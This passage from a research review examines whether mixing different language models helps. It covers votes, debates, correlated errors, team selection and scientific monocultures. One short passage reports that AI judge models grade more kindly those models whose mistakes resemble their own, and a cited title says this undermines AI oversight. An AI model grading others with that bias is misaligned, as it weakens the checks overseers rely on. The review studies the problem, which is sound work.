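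Random sampling can therefore produce useful variety, although it looks like the shallowest of Singer and Garzino Demo's three sources. It can do so only if the model has more than one plausible way to approach the problem. In ResearchGym, more than 20 runs all led to the same recipe, so choosing the best of them would still have left other approaches untested.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) combined several kinds of protection in a simulated research community called Station. Three of its six agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each chose its own research direction, and new agents worked alone for a period before they could read other agents' papers. A supervisor agent made the others keep to a direction for a minimum time, much as Frey and Šešelja's simulated scientists waited before switching theories.

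Du and Chung gave Station the questions behind three published papers and withheld the answers. Station recovered 62.7 per cent of the papers' main findings on average, while rival systems with central control or a fixed procedure recovered between 14 and 21 per cent. On one task, removing both the supervisor and the regular pauses for self-assessment lowered Station's result from 76 to 58 per cent. This suggests that persistence helped, but because both were removed together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

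Station differed from its rivals in so many ways that its success can't be credited to the mixture of models. Bisht and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the mixture contributed much. Running Station with six copies of one model and no other changes would directly test whether the mixture matters.

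## Votes and debates among AI models

Many systems have a simpler purpose than Station's open-ended research. They use several models to answer one question, and need a way to turn the replies into a single answer. There are three common methods:

- In repeated sampling, one model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the most common answer wins.
- In a mixed vote, different models answer separately and the most common answer wins.
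- In a debate, agents first answer separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning and revise their own. They usually vote after two or three rounds.

Repeated sampling corrects only mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On half of them its answers are right 80 per cent of the time, and on the other half 40 per cent, so a single answer is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of nine answers will be right about 98 per cent of the time on the first half but only 27 per cent on the second. Overall accuracy therefore rises only to about 62 per cent.

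A mixed vote can do better on the second half if the other models tend towards the right answers there. In a debate, the first answers are as independent as in a vote, but the later ones are not, because an agent may correct itself after reading a good argument or join a wrong majority.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses among them would match 33 per cent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

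Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74 per cent.

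Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people working independently would also choose them. Faulty answer keys may explain part of why more accurate models share more mistakes. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake.

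Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match 82 per cent of the time by chance. If two models with the same accuracy match 91 per cent of the time, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

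Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. A surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends partly on the questions asked.

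### When every model fails at once

A correlation between pairs of models does not determine how a larger group will do. In the two cases below, three models, A, B and C, each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair has exactly one of those questions in common:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that are wrong, first case | A, B, C | A | B | C | 3 of 4 |
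| Models that are wrong, second case | A, B | A, C | B, C | None | 1 of 4 |

The majority does better in the first case because the shared errors all fall on one question. But someone who could always recognise a right answer would do better in the second case, because at least one model is right on every question.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 17, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent. Neither voting nor any other rule that picks one member's answer can succeed on a problem that every member gets wrong.

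The form of the question also matters, because multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all the models share. In a large group, some model is likely to pick the right option by chance. On 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose correctly each time. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10 questions.

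### Votes against the best member

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, compared majority votes with the most accurate member of each team. He formed every possible team of three from a pool of models and repeated this on three tests:

| Test | Models in the pool | Teams whose vote beat their best member | Average change from the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 10% | −3.7 points |
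| Common misconceptions | 22 | 4.7% | −2.7 points |
| Questions that combine several documents | 20 | 0.6% | −7.1 points |

In every team, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the other two members overruled a correct answer from the best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. The comparison slightly favours the best member, because Kim identified it from the same questions. When he used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to test the teams, voting beat the best member in 16, 13 and 3 per cent of teams.

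Using some common measures of diversity to choose a team would lead to worse choices. One of them counts the questions that two models do not both get right, so two models that got everything wrong would have the highest possible score. Across Kim's teams, this score correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so picking teams by it would mostly mean picking weak models.

Using different models helps more when they are about equally good. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers sampled from the best one. The mixed votes were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for samples from a single model. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was only 2 points and could have been due to chance.

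A developer can also select directly for variety. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for choosing three of eleven small models. On seven tests, random teams averaged about 71.9 per cent. Choosing members only for accuracy raised the average by about 2.8 points, to 74.7, and choosing members that were accurate and also made different errors raised it another 0.8 points, to 75.5.

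### Mixed teams of small models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested votes and debates in 230 mixed teams of small models. Their main comparison used 80 teams of three. In a debate, each model answered once in each of three rounds. In the matching vote, each model answered three times without seeing any other answers, so both methods used nine answers. The votes were right 89.4 per cent of the time and the debates 88.4 per cent. This small difference appeared again with a second set of questions. In teams of four, votes and debates did about equally well.

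Votes could also beat the best single model by a wide margin. Ferreira and colleagues found 19 cases, all on knowledge tasks with weak or middling teams, in which debate beat the best member by at least 10 points. In these cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points and voting gained 16.4.

Part of that gain probably came from repeated sampling, because the best member had answered only once. When Ferreira and colleagues had each model answer nine times and took a vote over its answers, accuracy rose by an average of 7 points on one knowledge test and 8 on another across all 23 models. The 19 cases are also ones in which debate had done unusually well. They show that a mixed vote can be very useful to someone who has only weak models, but the mixture itself contributes less than they suggest.

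Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, obtained a much worse result for mixed teams. They built teams of ten agents, with five copies of each of two models, and compared them with teams made up of ten copies of one model. In some runs the agents debated. In others, each agent revised its own answer without seeing anyone else's. The mixed team did worse than the better same-model team in six of eight comparisons:

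| Models | Test | Debate: mixed team | Debate: best same-model team | Separate revision: mixed team | Separate revision: best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | Arithmetic | 33.7% | 58.8% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama | Academic questions | 48.3% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | Arithmetic | 62.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral | Academic questions | 48.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 65.3% |

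In their 19 cases, Ferreira and colleagues compared a team with one answer from its best member, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna compared a team with ten copies of its best member that had also had time to revise their answers. A single Qwen agent that answered once got 25.6 per cent on the arithmetic test, so the mixed team's 33.7 per cent would have been an improvement by Ferreira and colleagues' standard.

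Gaps in ability explain most of the rest. On the academic questions, debating teams made up only of Llama agents scored 45.0 per cent, about 16 points below all-Qwen teams and 17 below all-Ministral teams. Teams that were half Llama scored in between, as one would expect when a weak model has half of the votes. But on arithmetic, the debating team of Qwen and Llama did worse than a team of either model alone, which a gap in ability cannot explain. This result may not be reliable, because each mixed team had only one run of 100 questions.

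Conformity also made teams lose some right answers. Before the Qwen and Llama team debated the academic questions, at least one of its agents had the right answer 74.7 per cent of the time. After the debate, the figure fell to 65.0 per cent, because some agents gave up right answers that nobody else in the team held. When agents instead revised their answers separately, it rose to 81.3 per cent. The Llama and Ministral team showed the same pattern.

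Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5 per cent of agents held the majority answer after a debate. That figure is weaker evidence of conformity, because the Qwen agents it describes had agreed about as much before they read one another's answers. Conformity cannot be the main reason for the mixed teams' poor results, because those teams did almost as badly when their agents revised their answers separately.

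### What a stronger model adds to a debate

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, measured the effect of ability gaps by replacing one of three identical agents with a different model. They then looked at how much the two remaining agents improved after the first exchange, compared with agents in a team of three identical copies. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, the improvement was roughly proportional to the product of two numbers:

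- the newcomer's advantage, meaning how much more accurate it was than the others on the same task
- the others' reception, meaning how often an agent with a wrong answer switched to the right one when the newcomer had it

Two later combinations tested this with the same pair of Qwen agents, which were right 58.7 per cent of the time. A newcomer with a 9.1-point advantage raised their accuracy by 7.9 points, and one with a 21.5-point advantage raised it by 16.9. Reception was about 60 per cent in both cases, so the larger gain came from the newcomer's greater ability.

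Adding weaker agents barely improved accuracy, even when the others often accepted their answers. On questions that required several documents, two Gemma agents were joined by a Qwen agent that was 10.8 points less accurate. When the Gemma agents were wrong and the Qwen agent was right, they adopted its answer 62.5 per cent of the time. But it misled them almost as often as it helped, and their accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

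Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's success is partly built in, because the improvement and the reception rate both depend on the same changed answers. The final majority was never more accurate than the most influential member had been at its best. The debates mainly passed a strong model's answers on to weaker ones, so a user who knew which model was strongest could have asked only that one. In Hong and Page's relay, by contrast, one agent's partial solution gives another a new place to start.

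### More samples, more computation or better members

A multi-agent system usually produces many answers, so it can beat a single answer even if the exchange between agents adds nothing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies to see how often this had happened. The multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated samples from one model.

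One of the studies compared debate among five agents with a single model's answer and with a simple vote on the answers the agents gave before debating. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, the single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, debate 71.5 per cent, and the vote 74.7 per cent. Debate was therefore 4.5 percentage points better than a single model but about 3 points worse than the vote.

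The nine studies are not a representative sample, since six of them were designed to question the value of such systems. Many of the 53 advantages that disappeared were small enough to have been due to chance. However, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment gave a similar result. Five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 questions and were right 56.7 per cent of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers from the same model was right about 58 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The vote also used almost 30 per cent fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Debate uses more because each agent has to read the others' answers in every round.

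Debate also made unanimous agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. After debating, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers.

Communication helps more when agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on a task where each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates, and the evidence common to all five favoured the wrong one. Debating agents found the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for 30 separate answers with a similar total cost. But a random choice would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time. The debating agents seldom reported everything they knew, so most stayed with the wrong candidate.

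Simpler ways of making agents different did not help either. Ferreira and colleagues varied the sampling temperature within a team, which made no clear difference. They also assigned personas to copies of the same model. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tests, compared with a debate without personas. Making the personas very different recovered part of this loss, but teams still did better without them. Personas may do less harm in larger models.

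Even a careful experiment may not give a single figure for the value of diversity. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), Donghwan Kim gave three candidate answers to another model, which wrote the final answer. He compared this with giving it one candidate, or one candidate repeated three times. He then replaced the three models that supplied the candidates with stronger ones, which also had more time to reason:

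| What the final model received | Original candidates | Stronger candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One candidate repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The stronger models raised accuracy by 20.5 points when there were three separate candidates. How much of this gain counts as a benefit of diversity depends on the comparison. The advantage of three separate candidates over one rose by 10.3 points, from −3.7 to 6.7, but their advantage over a repeated candidate rose by only 0.7, from 2.7 to 3.3 (differences are inexact because of rounding).

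The difference comes from repetition, which lowered accuracy when the candidates were weak and raised it when they were strong, perhaps because the final model treated three copies of a candidate as agreement. Kim does not regard either comparison as the correct one. The first is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for three models instead of one, although it also includes the effect of giving the final model more text.

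### Researchers who rely on the same models

Scientists who consult the same few models may also lose independence. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI tools could lead to scientific monocultures, in which the questions, methods and viewpoints that suit the tools crowd out others. They argued this would make science less innovative and more vulnerable to error. Researchers might not notice, because they could believe they were exploring every promising hypothesis while exploring only those the tools could test.

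Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so scientists who use several of them to check a claim have less protection than they may think. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error does not account for the whole difference. Still, funders who used language models to screen proposals could all reject the same unusual ideas.

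Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. If AI reviewers assess scientific papers in the same way, they may favour work that another model helped to write.

A researcher who relies on a model can also miss valid alternatives even when every answer it gives is correct. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. To measure it, they list or group the valid answers to a question, ask a model the question many times, and calculate what share of the valid answers appears. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are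 infinitely many prime numbers, but leading models, given ten attempts each, produced only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 per cent of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein.

Einstein is a reasonable answer to that question, and Euclid's proof may serve a student well if they need only one. But diversity is lost when thousands of people ask and all get the same answer. Tang and Yang found that AI-generated research ideas are closer to one another than human papers are, which suggests that hypotheses can lose diversity in a similar way.

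These studies measure models' output but not how researchers use it. Researchers can ask for alternatives, and Kirsten and colleagues found that stronger prompting brought out some of the missing variety, though a substantial gap remained. Specialists can also supply alternatives from their own knowledge. The narrowing may therefore be greatest when researchers consult a model about an unfamiliar field, where they are less likely to notice what it has left out.
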